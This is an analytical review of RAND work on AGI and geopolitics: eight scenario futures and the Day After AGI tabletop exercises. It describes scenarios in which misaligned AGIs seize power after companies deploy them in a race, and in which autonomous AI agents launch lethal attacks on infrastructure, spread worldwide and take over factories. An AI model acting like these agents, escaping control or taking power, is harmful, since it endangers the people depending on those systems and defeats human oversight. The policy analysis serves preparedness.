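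Suppose the United States dominates, as in the New '90s, but alignment fails. The AGIs that design its weapons and conduct its research would then have goals of their own. This satisfies the first assumption behind the AGI Coup, but not the other three. In the coup scenario, companies deploy unsafe systems because they are racing, while the US program in the New '90s is more than a year ahead and could use some of that lead for testing.

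The change to the AGI Coup is therefore most plausible if officials wrongly believe they have aligned the system, come to depend on it and discover the mistake too late. Centralization could make this worse because one program could copy the same undetected flaw into every system it deploys, whereas rival developers might use different training methods and make different mistakes.

Different assumptions separate other pairs of futures. If an accident comes too late for a treaty to work, the Corked Bottle may become the Wild Frontier. If AI begins to favor attackers, the US government has more reason to abandon the coalition story's open development and take control, as it does in the New '90s.

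Pavel and colleagues drew on assumption-based planning and explain many assumptions, but they set no thresholds for deciding that one has failed. For cheap AGI, a useful signpost would be what it would cost an independent group to reproduce the previous year's best model. A sharp fall in that cost would be an early warning that chip controls were losing their effect, giving officials time to prepare.

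### Whether AGI will stay expensive

Six of the eight stories work only if AGI stays expensive, or at least depends on inputs that a few actors can control. Without those limits, the coalition could not hold back its rivals, Cold War 2 would gain many more competitors, and the Corked Bottle treaty could not keep AGI away from nonstate groups. The United States would lose its monopoly in the New '90s, and small developers would join the few companies in the AGI Coup. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, controlling the chip supply would no longer be enough to stop a rival. Only the Wild Frontier requires cheap AGI, while Authoritarian Advantage depends much more on how governments use the technology than on what it costs.

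Another RAND paper from 2025, *Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence*, disputes the common view that AGI will emerge from ever-larger language models, according to the American Enterprise Institute article *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025). Such models can be confidently wrong, and they may fail when someone rewords a simple problem, which suggests that they memorize instead of reasoning. High-quality training text is also limited, and the energy required is becoming prohibitively expensive.

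The researchers recommend that the United States support a portfolio of approaches in its competition with China. These include physics-infused neural networks, which use known physical laws as well as data, and brain-inspired computing, which draws on how nerve cells process information. Both could make AI cheaper, because a model that starts with the laws of physics may need fewer examples and many designers of brain-inspired chips aim to reduce power use. If either approach led to AGI, export controls designed around today's chips might not restrict it.

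A country with restricted access to those chips has a good reason to look for such a route. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes a related point. It argues that language models have dominated the American discussion and that choosing the wrong path could put the United States at a strategic disadvantage, so there is an urgent need to examine the approaches other countries may be pursuing.

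The case against language models has weakened since RAND's paper appeared, at least on reasoning. In RAND's *What to Expect from AI in 2026* (2026), an interview published in February, William Marcellino said that the models were "powerful but brittle" and could not really do mathematics, though he added that they could win gold in a mathematics competition. Later in 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. The history of the field also favors scaling. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* cites AI researcher Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", that general methods using brute-force computation usually work better than attempts to recreate human thinking. The alternatives to scaling are not necessarily cheap either, since researchers are betting billions on them.

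The objections about text and energy don't depend on whether models can reason. If good data and electricity become scarce but scaling still works, AGI becomes more expensive and fewer actors can afford it, which could lead to more centralization. The shortages could also lead to less centralization if they push developers toward a cheaper method.

In another RAND report, *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Alkire and Ahmadi (2025) describe three ways that data and algorithms could affect whether large models are worthwhile. If developers run out of useful data, small and specialized systems dominate the market. If developers can generate more data but their algorithms cannot learn enough from it, work on large models continues but small ones probably still dominate. If both data and algorithms improve, ever-larger models remain important.

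Small models dominate in two of these three cases, but a cheap system that does one job well is not AGI. Those two cases are therefore better evidence that AGI might not come soon from scaling than that everyone will be able to afford it, as in the Wild Frontier.

RAND's *What DeepSeek Means for AI Competition* (2025) notes that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, joined the world's top language models in early 2025, although it was cheaper to develop and run than its American competitors. This suggests that a follower can get close to the leaders for less money, but the leaders' next advance may still be expensive.

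"Expensive" can refer to the cost of developing the first AGI, obtaining a copy or running it. Pavel and colleagues point out that model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, are easy to upload and download. The Wild Frontier could therefore arrive even if the first AGI cost hundreds of billions of dollars, because a thief would not have to pay for training. Running the stolen model would still take chips and electricity, so a criminal group might run a few copies while a large government ran millions. Many actors would then have AGI, but a few would have most of its labor. The grid has no row for this outcome, though it may be more likely than either extreme.

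### Problems with the two axes

Pavel and colleagues admit that their axes are not independent. Cheaper training makes it harder for one country to dominate, while decisions made during an international rivalry can concentrate or spread development. In the New '90s scenario, for instance, the US government centralizes AGI development because AI favors attackers, and this centralization then helps determine the final balance of power.

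They also conclude that centralization is perhaps the most crucial factor in AGI development. The grid can't support this claim, because both rows contain all four outcomes. Knowing only that development is centralized, a reader can't tell from the grid whether the United States, China, the AGIs or nobody will benefit. That depends on each story's other assumptions, such as whether alignment works and which political system adapts better. The interviews offer some support for the claim, but they are expert opinion and not a result of the scenario analysis.

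Some stories also fit their rows poorly. The AGI Coup is supposed to have one leading actor, but in the story several companies race to build AGI, and their haste helps cause the disaster. Power becomes centralized only after the AGIs take over. In Authoritarian Advantage, China leads in commercial use, and the story doesn't say that China alone develops AGI. The bottom row thus mixes control over development with dominance afterward, a distinction that matters to a policymaker trying to prevent either one.

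The columns omit some important outcomes. Pavel and colleagues considered a fifth outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain power over the rest of the world, but folded it into the first two columns because such gains often favor one side. The Cold War 2 scenario comes closest, but it focuses on the balance between Washington and Beijing. For most other countries, the important change would be that two governments had AGI and they did not. This outcome could also give the two rivals a shared interest in keeping the technology to themselves.

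The eight futures also leave out an outcome that is good for everyone. The New Renaissance, one of the draft scenarios, has no clear place in a grid that records relative power. If AGI cured diseases and made every country richer without changing their rank, the result would fit none of the four columns. Some interviewees also favored a "CERN for AI", a multilateral body that would centralize AGI development, modeled on the European physics laboratory. None of the eight stories includes such a body, although one that did would test whether centralization could work without one country dominating.

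The team chose futures for their impact, not their probability, but to fill every cell it also had to write a story for each combination, whether or not it was a natural one. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) later reviewed the wider field and its methodological gaps.

### Two halts that don't stop AGI

Pavel and colleagues define a halt as an end to AGI development before AGI exists, so that AGI has no effect on geopolitics. Neither story in that column meets this definition.

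RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), the newsletter that announced the report, described the Corked Bottle as a future in which the world halts AGI development. In the full scenario, both leading countries secretly continue. The treaty slows them down, but they still explore military uses and consider breaking the agreement openly. This scenario about cheating on arms control is useful because officials negotiating a treaty need to know how it might fail. But it offers little evidence about whether a halt could work, since the failure is part of the premise.

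Mushroom Cloud Computing stops even earlier. Pavel and colleagues label it "War" in their grid, but the story ends with China considering drastic action and the danger of conflict growing. No one uses a nuclear weapon or stops developing AGI. A complete story would have to explain how a war ended AGI development, perhaps by destroying Taiwan's chip factories. But data centers elsewhere would keep running on the chips they already had, and a government at war might devote more resources to military AI.

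The analogies provide little reason to think that an attack would stop AGI for good. Pearl Harbor brought the United States into a war during which it built the atomic bomb. Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges without ending the nuclear program. The invasion of Iraq removed a government, but inspectors found no active program to build nuclear weapons. These cases do support the claim that states use force because they fear a rival's technology, and Iraq is a strong example of acting on a mistaken belief.

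A real halt would require a separate scenario in which governments agree on what developers may not build, detect secret projects and make compliance more attractive than cheating for many years. Even then, countries would continue to gain or lose power depending on how well they used the AI they had. AEI quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who argued in 2025 that existing models would cause a decade of major changes across entire professions even if AI development stopped.

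### Six factors and three policy implications

Pavel and colleagues conclude with six factors that influence the future:

- how centralized AGI development is
- whether the United States and China cooperate, compete or fight
- how governments work with private companies
- whether international institutions can govern AGI
- whether developers can align it
- how well societies adapt to economic and social disruption

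The researchers say that these factors emerged consistently across the scenarios and interviews. The interviews guided the design of the scenarios, so this consistency is weaker evidence than it sounds. The list still usefully supplements the grid. Even with only two settings per factor, it would give 64 combinations, compared with the grid's eight cells. A planner could keep the same cell and change a factor to see whether a policy still worked. For example, the New '90s would be much less stable if the US government controlled AGI but couldn't prevent mass unemployment.

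In their conclusion, Pavel and colleagues cite the democratic coalition to show that governance depends on trust between major powers and on institutions that can monitor compliance. The example is confusing because the trust in that scenario is between the United States and its allies, who work together to deny AGI to their rivals. The Corked Bottle better illustrates why monitoring matters between adversaries.

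Pavel and colleagues say they make no specific policy recommendations based on the scenarios' assumptions, but they draw three broad implications: the United States should maintain its lead in AI research, development and talent; it should build strong alliances around shared principles for governing AGI; and developing robust safety and alignment measures may be necessary whichever future occurs. They don't say how much money to spend or which agencies should act.

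They argue for maintaining the US lead because it helps in several favorable futures, but planning under deep uncertainty requires considering the bad ones too. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, a growing US lead frightens China. In the AGI Coup, competition encourages companies to deploy unsafe systems. In the Wild Frontier, the lead would not last. A lead may still be worth having, but a government would need to reassure its rivals and leave developers enough time for testing.

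Alliances are essential to the democratic coalition because the chip supply chain crosses several countries. They matter less in the New '90s, where the United States depends little on others. The Corked Bottle also requires an agreement with China, which an alliance designed to exclude China could make harder to reach.

Safety and alignment work comes closest to a no-regret option, one worth taking in any of the eight futures. It could prevent accidents in the Wild Frontier and help keep the New '90s from becoming the AGI Coup. But better methods for making AI obey its operators could also help the surveillance state in Authoritarian Advantage.

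## How the Day After AGI exercises work, and the two about a Chinese lead

In a Day After AGI exercise, 10 to 16 people play the president's senior security advisers, learn of a crisis involving AI, and have two hours to recommend a response. Readers of Pavel and colleagues' eight futures, by contrast, learn how each world came about and judge it without having to make any decisions.

RAND runs the exercises through its Infinite Potential platform, using the same scenarios with different audiences. When the first report came out, Girven, a RAND researcher on the project, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios over the previous year, with more than 1,400 player hours. That is an average of 13 or 14 players per two-hour run.

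### A run from start to finish

Smith and colleagues explain the format in their report on the Robot Insurgency scenario. They first invited officials whose current or most recent office worked on AI policy. They added people from agencies that AGI might affect, people other invitees recommended, and analysts from RAND, universities and other think tanks. They scheduled a run only when they expected at least ten players with varied backgrounds. Players don't have to prepare.

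In the standard version, players simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs the meeting. Each player represents the interests of one post on the committee, but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held it. Some groups skip the roles and answer from their own experience.

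The designers set the crisis 12 to 18 months ahead because AI is improving quickly and they want to explore dangers that could arise soon. They tell players to assume that technology and world politics have barely changed, except where the scenario specifies otherwise. The Robot Insurgency runs began in spring 2025 with a crisis set in late 2025 or early 2026, somewhat less than 12 months ahead.

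A run and its analysis have six steps:

1. **First briefing.** An expert presents intelligence reports and public information about the crisis, and players ask questions.
2. **First discussion.** The facilitator leads the group through its objectives, the courses of action that its fictional staff has prepared, and their likely consequences. The group decides what to recommend to the president.
3. **Second briefing.** The crisis moves on, usually for the worse but sometimes just in an unexpected direction.
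4. **Second discussion.** Players respond to the new facts, then look back at their earlier advice. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or limit the damage.
5. **Notes.** Dedicated notetakers record the discussion, including needs that players imply without stating them.
6. **Coding.** After several runs of the same scenario, RAND analysts who watched them go through the notes and sort what they find into key issues, capabilities and playbooks.

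A *key issue* is a judgment on which the players' advice depends. A *capability* is something they wish the government could do, and a *playbook* is a plan for doing it. If a company told the White House that it had built AGI, whether the claim was true would be a key issue, and the ability to test the system would be a capability. A playbook would lay out who contacts the company, which laboratory runs the tests and who briefs the president. Before a real crisis, key issues call for research, capabilities for investment and playbooks for drafting.

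### Why RAND uses games

The exercises are based on the prediction that crises will drive AGI policy more than early legislation will. In support, Smith and colleagues cite *Riding the Coming Wave*, a 2025 working paper in which Predd argues that the United States urgently needs contingency plans for AGI.

But someone first has to work out what the plans should contain. Smith and colleagues argue that games are useful when researchers don't yet know which factors matter in a problem or how they are related. An analyst building a mathematical model of a crisis has to choose its variables, and a discussion among people who have worked on finance, diplomacy and intelligence may bring up some that the analyst never considered.

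RAND used the same approach when the internet was new to security planners. For its 1995 exercises on information warfare, RAND imagined a conflict around 2000 between Iran and the United States and its allies, centered on a threat to Saudi Arabia. It ran the exercise six times between January and June, revising it along the way and using each run to refine basic concepts. Smith and colleagues also made small changes between runs of Robot Insurgency to sharpen the discussion. Such changes are sensible when the purpose is to understand a problem, but they make the runs harder to compare, because participants may answer differently due to the new wording.

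Sean Lawson, who writes about cybersecurity policy, is skeptical of this whole tradition. In *The Day After 2* (2026), he criticizes AI companies for rehearsing the aftermath of a catastrophic cyberattack, and argues that cyber policy has followed the same failed script for thirty years: catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterward, unless a scenario frightens it into acting sooner. News media then treat the scenario as evidence of the threat.

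Lawson is criticizing the companies, not RAND, but Predd's prediction resembles part of the script, though that doesn't make it wrong. A contingency plan can be worth writing for a crisis that will probably never come, and Girven describes the aim of the exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". Lawson's warning does apply to how people use the results. For instance, players in two Robot Insurgency runs worried about public panic, which shows that they would want a plan for communicating with the public but isn't evidence that the public would panic.

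### Two Moonshots

RAND's first exercise report, published on October 14, 2025, covers six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading US company tells the government that it has crossed a performance threshold that it considers AGI, and asks for direct support.

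China therefore doesn't have AGI when the game begins, only a budget and a deadline, and the players must decide how seriously to take them. Even with perfect intelligence about the program, they couldn't know whether it would succeed, because a government can spend $200 billion without getting the breakthrough it wants. How Washington learned of the program also matters. In Girven's shorter summary, China *announces* it, which could be a bluff or an attempt to attract talent. A decision discovered by intelligence agencies is less likely to be staged for foreigners, although the agencies could have misunderstood it.

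The second turn seems to put the United States ahead, but the evidence comes from a company that wants the government's help and chose the threshold itself. A system could pass that threshold and still have gaps that matter in military or scientific work, in which case the officials would be discussing a smaller advance than they thought.

Predd and colleagues report that players needed to judge the technical claims behind both the Chinese timetable and the company's request. The players wanted the government to have enough expertise of its own to understand frontier AI at home and abroad. They also wanted a framework for working with the companies that build advanced AI, so that the two sides wouldn't have to invent one during the crisis.

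#### What might speed up American work

Players debated what was holding US companies back. They often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and they saw opportunities to give AI labs access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

These measures would work at different speeds. Looser energy rules would do little within China's own 12-month deadline if companies still had to build the power plants. Money could help sooner if it bought existing computing power, though other users would then lose it. Data might be the quickest to provide, but classified data would also make the lab a better target for Chinese spies. If spies stole a model trained on it, the United States could lose its lead and some of its secrets.

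#### How views on being first divided the players

The players also debated exactly how China would endanger the United States if it reached AGI first. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give its owner a lasting first-mover advantage, and what long-term benefits using it might bring.

Predd and colleagues found that players' views of first-mover advantage influenced how seriously they considered measures that could help American AI development but make the security relationship with China less stable. A player might risk a dangerous confrontation to stop China from keeping a lead for decades, but not to stop it from keeping one for six months.

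Players who believed in a first-mover advantage also favored a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual processes. Doing so could save weeks, but it would also give agencies less chance to challenge the assumptions behind the response, such as the company's claim to have built AGI.

Players' definitions of AGI affected how much time they thought they had. Someone who imagines a system that rapidly improves itself may think the government has only days to act, while someone who imagines one that can do most office work may expect its effects to spread over years.

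#### How views on safety divided them

Players also disagreed about whether the greater danger was AI threatening humanity or America falling behind China. Those more worried about China recommended measures to counter its progress or accelerate America's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an entente, an understanding between rivals short of an alliance, for humanity's longer-term security.

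Predd and colleagues report this disagreement separately from the one about being first. Combining the two gives four positions. The advice in the table is partly inferred from their findings, since they don't describe each combination.

| | Falling behind China is the greater danger | AI's threat to humanity is the greater danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Being first brings a lasting advantage** | Accelerate US work, hinder China's, and accept some risk of conflict | Seek an agreement, but insist on strict checks because a cheater could gain a permanent lead |
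| **A follower can soon catch up** | Accelerate US work, but avoid measures that could start a conflict | Seek an agreement, and give up some of the lead to get it |

The hardest position belongs to a player who believes the first AGI brings lasting power but might also threaten humanity. Racing could bring about the disaster, but stopping alone could leave China in control. This player needs an agreement more than any other player does, but would also lose the most if China broke it.

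Judging from the table, research showing that followers catch up quickly would give people on both sides of the disagreement about safety a reason to avoid the measures most likely to start a war, though it wouldn't settle that disagreement. Evidence about safety would have a less predictable effect. A player who learned that AI was harder to control than expected might want an agreement with China, or might want the United States to build AGI first because they trusted American developers to be more careful.

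However, the exercise doesn't establish that views about first-mover advantage *cause* people to recommend aggressive policies. Some players may have arrived distrusting China and favoring a hard line, then found the idea of a lasting advantage persuasive because it supported their position. RAND could test this by briefing some groups that rivals will catch up within three months and otherwise similar groups that the lead will last ten years. If the second set recommended riskier measures, the belief in a lasting lead would probably be responsible.

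### Cyber Surprise and AI-enabled attacks

In March 2026, RAND reported on Cyber Surprise, its second exercise about a Chinese lead. Girven had already named it as one of the scenarios RAND planned to report on.

A lead in cyber operations raises a narrower problem than a race to AGI. Officials can see that a system can break into a power company without agreeing on whether it is generally intelligent. They need to know which networks it can enter and how quickly defenders can repair them. Such a lead may not last long, because a security flaw loses its value once everyone has fixed it. It also gives less warning. In Two Moonshots, Washington has up to a year to respond to China's program, whereas a country with a new way into American networks could use it before anyone in Washington knew it existed.

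RAND also explored AI-enabled attacks in a workshop project separate from the Day After AGI series. The resulting report, *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), is about AI systems that can plan and carry out offensive cyber operations. It is meant to give policymakers a way to make decisions before anyone knows exactly what such systems can do or when they will arrive. The report provides guiding questions for seven areas of government action: work with private companies, diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, commerce, military operations and intelligence.

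The list of areas is useful because a cyberattack that uses AI can involve several agencies. If the attacker rents computing power from an American company through a foreign bank, the government might ask the company to close the account, ask the bank's home country for help, impose sanctions or attack the attacker's own network. Closing the account too soon could prevent intelligence agencies from watching what the attacker does next. Guiding questions can reveal such conflicts, but officials still have to decide which agency's approach to follow.

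Hodgson and colleagues recommend more wargames, more AI experts in government with better access, tougher critical infrastructure, and responsible use of AI in cyberdefense. In the Robot Insurgency runs, players independently asked for several of the same things, including resilient infrastructure, a way to analyze AI systems quickly, and AI-enabled defenses. This agreement is mildly encouraging, but it would count for more if it had come from people other than the security officials and analysts RAND usually consults.

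Events soon reduced the uncertainty behind the report. RAND had tested whether AI helped people carry out offensive cyber tasks. Participants generally struggled even with AI, the improvement was not statistically significant, and hardly anyone completed the harder challenges. But *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI of April 2026 made such operations much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise.

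This is a problem for exercises that tell players to assume little technological change over the next 12 to 18 months. A cyber scenario that seemed far-fetched in early 2025 might have seemed ordinary by mid-2026. If players in the later runs recommended stronger defenses, they might have been responding to the news rather than the scenario. RAND can fix this by updating its briefings, but that changes the exercise, so RAND can't simply combine the new results with the old ones.

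### What the exercises can show

The exercises are best at finding gaps, which doesn't require a representative sample. If one former official points out that no agency has the job of checking a company's claim to have built AGI, RAND can look up whether that is true, even if none of the other 12 players noticed. The players could be wrong, since some capabilities are classified, but their mistake would be fairly easy to discover.

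The exercises can also show that two sensible policies are hard to combine. In Robot Insurgency, players wanted to prepare for conflict with China if China was behind the cyberattack, but to work closely with China if the attacker was an uncontrolled AI. They recognized that doing both at once would be very difficult. Someone listing policy options alone might include both without noticing the problem.

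These games are much less useful for learning how common an opinion is. Six runs of Two Moonshots, with ten to 16 players each, would involve 60 to 96 people, but for many purposes they are closer to six observations than to that many independent opinions. The players hear one another, and a confident former deputy secretary can change the direction of the whole discussion.

The players also varied widely between runs. Smith and colleagues list 50 participants in the four Robot Insurgency runs, of whom 17 were current or former government principals or staff and 33 were analysts. All 11 players in the fourth run had government experience. The third run had one current or former staff member, no principals, two senior analysts and nine junior ones. Junior analysts' discussion provides little evidence about how a cabinet would behave, though they may be just as good at spotting a missing plan.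 The report gives the number of runs in which some topics came up but doesn't identify those runs, so readers can't tell whether the experienced officials had different concerns.

RAND's analysts also strongly influence the results. They write the scenario and the options that the fictional staff presents, and later decide which needs the players implied. Another analyst might read the same notes and produce a different list of needs. Having two people code the notes separately and comparing their results would test this, but Smith and colleagues don't report doing so.

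The format also makes it almost certain that players will wish the government had prepared. The Day After AGI exercises put them in a crisis without the tools to handle it, usually make the crisis worse, and then record what they wish they had. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* describes a common finding across the center's work: governments must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. The specific tools players name are more informative than their agreement that preparation is a good idea. But players don't have to pay for anything on their list, while a real government would have to choose between an AI testing laboratory and backup systems for the power grid.

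### Why they can't show which policy works

Because the designers prepare both turns in advance, the players don't find out what their advice would have led to. A group in Two Moonshots might recommend sabotaging Chinese data centers or offering China an agreement. Either way, the next major event is the American company's announcement. Nobody plays the Chinese government, so players can only discuss how it would react.

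A second team could play the Chinese government and respond to the first team's choices. This could expose plans that work only if China does nothing. But the players still wouldn't learn what the real Chinese government would do, because the second team would also be guessing.

Researchers can also design games as experiments. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a publication on defense and foreign policy, describes Tantalus, a game about deterrence in cyberspace. Players choose an action before receiving any threats that other players have made to deter them, so researchers can examine whether the threats change their choices. With enough players, they can compare these decisions statistically.

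RAND's exercises lack this kind of control, but they let players raise issues that the designers didn't expect. A game like Tantalus would be unlikely to reveal that the government needs a new relationship with AI companies if its rules gave players no way to contact one. RAND's format suits an early look at a problem, but a controlled experiment is better once researchers have a specific question, such as whether belief in a lasting lead makes people accept more risk.

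Neither method can reproduce the pressures on a real government. In the two-hour exercise, a player can recommend bypassing the usual procedures without facing Congress, a lawsuit or a resentful department afterward. The players also know that nobody will die if they are wrong. This might make them bolder than real officials or more willing to admit uncertainty, and the exercise can't show which effect is stronger.

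### What RAND wants from further runs

To address some of these limits, Smith and colleagues plan to repeat scenarios with more carefully developed courses of action and give players some of the capabilities that earlier groups requested. In a new version of Robot Insurgency, for example, players might be able to analyze the cyberattack quickly and identify its source, or the government might already have invested in protecting critical infrastructure. RAND could then see whether the discussion improved and which capabilities made the most difference.

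In Two Moonshots, RAND could test the earlier findings by telling players in the second turn that government scientists had confirmed the company's claim. Players might get the better information they asked for and still disagree about safety and first-mover advantage. In that case, verification would be less useful than the first groups had hoped. It might still be worth having, since a false claim could otherwise lead the government into a costly program.

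Smith and colleagues also propose giving players ready-made playbooks to criticize. People often find it easier to spot flaws in a specific plan than to say what an ideal plan should contain. For instance, a player from the Treasury might notice that a plan to shut down data centers would also stop payments.

RAND also intends to compare results across scenarios. A capability that players request during a Chinese AGI program, a rogue AI attack and an engineered pandemic is probably a safer investment than one that helps in only one crisis. RAND can draw on 46 runs from four reports, which cover Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency, engineered viruses (Shenk and colleagues) and economic disruption (Sytsma and co-authors). *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND Europe and its partners have also used the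 method with officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. A comparison would have to account for who designed the exercises, because analysts at the same institution may keep finding a need for rapid AI analysis partly because they keep writing crises that require it.

The most ambitious plan is to run a single scenario often enough to judge which policies are best. Additional runs would show more reliably what players prefer, but a policy can be popular in 100 runs and still fail in a real crisis. To learn whether a policy works, the government would have to test parts of it outside the game. For example, it could check whether its scientists can evaluate a company's newest model in one week without advance notice.

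## Exercises about rogue AI, engineered viruses and social disruption

Players in Two Moonshots knew who the rival was and argued about how much its AGI program mattered. Robot Insurgency instead gave players a cyberattack that had already killed people, and they did not know who was behind it.

### The Robot Insurgency scenario

The attack in the first turn kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States. It hits cyber-physical systems, which are computer-controlled equipment such as autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the machinery of water and power systems. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks worldwide. The players discuss military options against the suspected states and whether to shut down digital systems before the damage spreads.

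A week later in the story, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world, have begun taking control of factories and don't communicate with anyone.

Smith and colleagues combine a cyberattack and a loss of control in one scenario because they consider the two risks related. A rogue AGI would exist on computers and have to act through them, at least initially, so the first days of a loss of control could look much like a foreign cyberattack. The first turn is probably more realistic than the second, in which the designers tell the players who was responsible. Real investigators might need months to work that out, or might never agree.

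### Why the response depended on who attacked

Players in all four runs tried to work out who was responsible for the attack, because their response would depend on the answer. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would quickly need China's help to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading.

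The players would have to choose between rushing U.S. forces toward the Taiwan Strait and asking Chinese officials for deep cooperation, because the United States could hardly do both. This table, the author's illustration, shows what could go wrong with either choice.

| | China carried out the attack | AI agents carried out the attack |
|---|---|---|
| **The US mobilizes against China** | May deter further attacks or a move on Taiwan, but risks a wider war | Risks war with a fellow victim while the agents keep spreading |
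| **The US cooperates with China** | Reveals American defenses to the attacker and gives it time to act | Lets both countries lock down their networks together |

How sure officials need to be of China's guilt before mobilizing depends on how much worse one mistake would be than the other. Suppose they think that mobilizing against an innocent China would do four times as much harm as cooperating with a guilty one. To minimize expected harm, they should mobilize only if they are more than 80 percent sure that China did it. At 80 percent, a one-in-five chance of the worse mistake balances a four-in-five chance of the lesser one. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50 percent.

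By the same arithmetic, better attribution is useful only if it changes the decision. In this example, raising officials' confidence from 60 to 75 percent wouldn't do that, but raising it to 95 percent would. A government investing in attribution should therefore ask whether its analysts could become confident enough, soon enough, to change what the president does.

Waiting for that evidence was difficult because the players feared more attacks. They said that not knowing what might come next would push them toward more aggressive responses and toward preventive measures, even disruptive ones. They would thus be under the most pressure to act forcefully when they knew least about whom to act against.

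Naming a culprit might not be enough, because players also wanted to know where the agents came from, who owned them and whether the attack was intentional. A Chinese company might have built the agents and then lost control of them, which would make China both the origin of the attack and a necessary partner in stopping it. A government that attacked deliberately could also claim that a company had lost control of its agents. Technical analysis might trace the code to its developer without showing whether anyone had ordered the attack.

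Conflict and cooperation may also be more compatible than the players thought. They worried that China or other states would exploit the crisis, and asked for flexible ways to deter them. A government could warn China against attacking Taiwan while exchanging data with it about the AI agents, much as Washington and Moscow negotiated arms limits while pointing missiles at each other. A rapid mobilization meant to preempt China would be much harder to combine with such an exchange.

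Players in every run said a back channel to China on rogue AI would help, and that the two governments should set it up before a crisis so they would already be familiar with the threat. During an attack, they could use it to coordinate their responses. It might also help with attribution if Chinese officials could provide samples of the agents from their own networks. A guilty government could offer fake samples, so the channel would work better if experts on both sides had agreed in advance what evidence would be convincing.

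### Measures that don't depend on the attacker

Because they might have to act before knowing who was responsible, players looked for no-regret options. They named three:

- strengthening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications networks
- isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised
- making plans to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles

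These measures make sense whichever suspect is responsible, but isolating a data center could cut off a hospital or payment company that depends on it. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* uses "no regret" in a stricter sense, for investments that would benefit societies today whether or not a new risk materializes. Better cyberdefenses qualify because ordinary criminals also attack power companies. Preparing to isolate data centers could qualify too, but actually isolating them does not, since nobody would do it without an attack. A government should decide how much to spend on that preparation based on how likely such an attack is.

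### What players wanted to be able to do

In every run, the players wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, which ones they could safely turn off or whether a coordinated shutdown was even possible. Lacking anything better, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. Energy is on that list, but officials would need to know which substation to disconnect and who could do it.

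A targeted shutdown would require an inventory of the country's cyber-physical systems and arrangements with the companies that make and operate them, some of which would be foreign because many robots come from abroad. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, because an attacker that had taken over the software could ignore a command sent through it. In the two runs that discussed how to introduce such switches, players raised concerns about security and civil rights. The government could use a switch meant for dangerous vehicles to stop a protester's vehicle, and a hacker who gained access to the switches could turn off an entire fleet.

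Players also wanted the government to be able to analyze an unfamiliar AI system quickly. This would mean capturing copies of the agents, studying how they behave and looking for countermeasures. The government could build its own team or make an agreement with AI labs, which employ most of the experts. Either way, it would depend on the owners of the affected networks, such as utility companies, for much of its information, and waiting for their records could delay the analysis.

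Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, players in all four runs wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can disable electronics over a wide area. A pulse strong enough to stop the agents could also destroy the equipment needed for recovery. Backup systems for finance, food and health care are therefore important for limiting damage from both the attack and the government's response.

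In one run, players pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. Officials might then be unable to trust a phone call from a power company or a message from Beijing. Players in every run recommended international cooperation, but only one group requested the secure communications that this cooperation and the back channel to China would need.

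The playbooks show further disagreements and practical problems. The five that Smith and colleagues list cover:

- public messaging
- diplomatic channels for international cooperation
- targeted shutdowns of vulnerable infrastructure
- continued AI research and development during a cyberattack
- rules of engagement for novel threats

At least some players in every run thought the United States would need AI to defend itself against AI, and wanted a plan for developing such defenses quickly. But training and running these defenses requires data centers, which other players might be about to disconnect. A useful playbook would identify in advance which computing facilities the defenders need and keep them separate from everything else.

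Two groups discussed public messaging, and neither reached a consensus. Some players thought the threat might justify a kind of civil defense, in which people destroyed dangerous machines themselves. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed and make the crisis worse. Both groups agreed that the government would need to communicate effectively, whatever it asked people to do.

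Players wanted a psychological analysis of the agents' intentions before communicating with them. Psychology may be the wrong expertise, because the agents might have been pursuing an ordinary task in a harmful way, without anything like hostility or fear. Officials would mostly need to predict what the agents would do if, for example, engineers cut their power or offered them something. Experiments on captured copies could provide better evidence than asking what a person would want in the agents' place.

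Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the designers' scenario, which helps explain why the players emphasized preparation so much.

### How the mix of players affects the findings

Some of these findings have better support than others, because the mix of officials and analysts varied so much between runs.

| Run | Current or former officials | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
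|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 17 | 18 | 15 | 50 |

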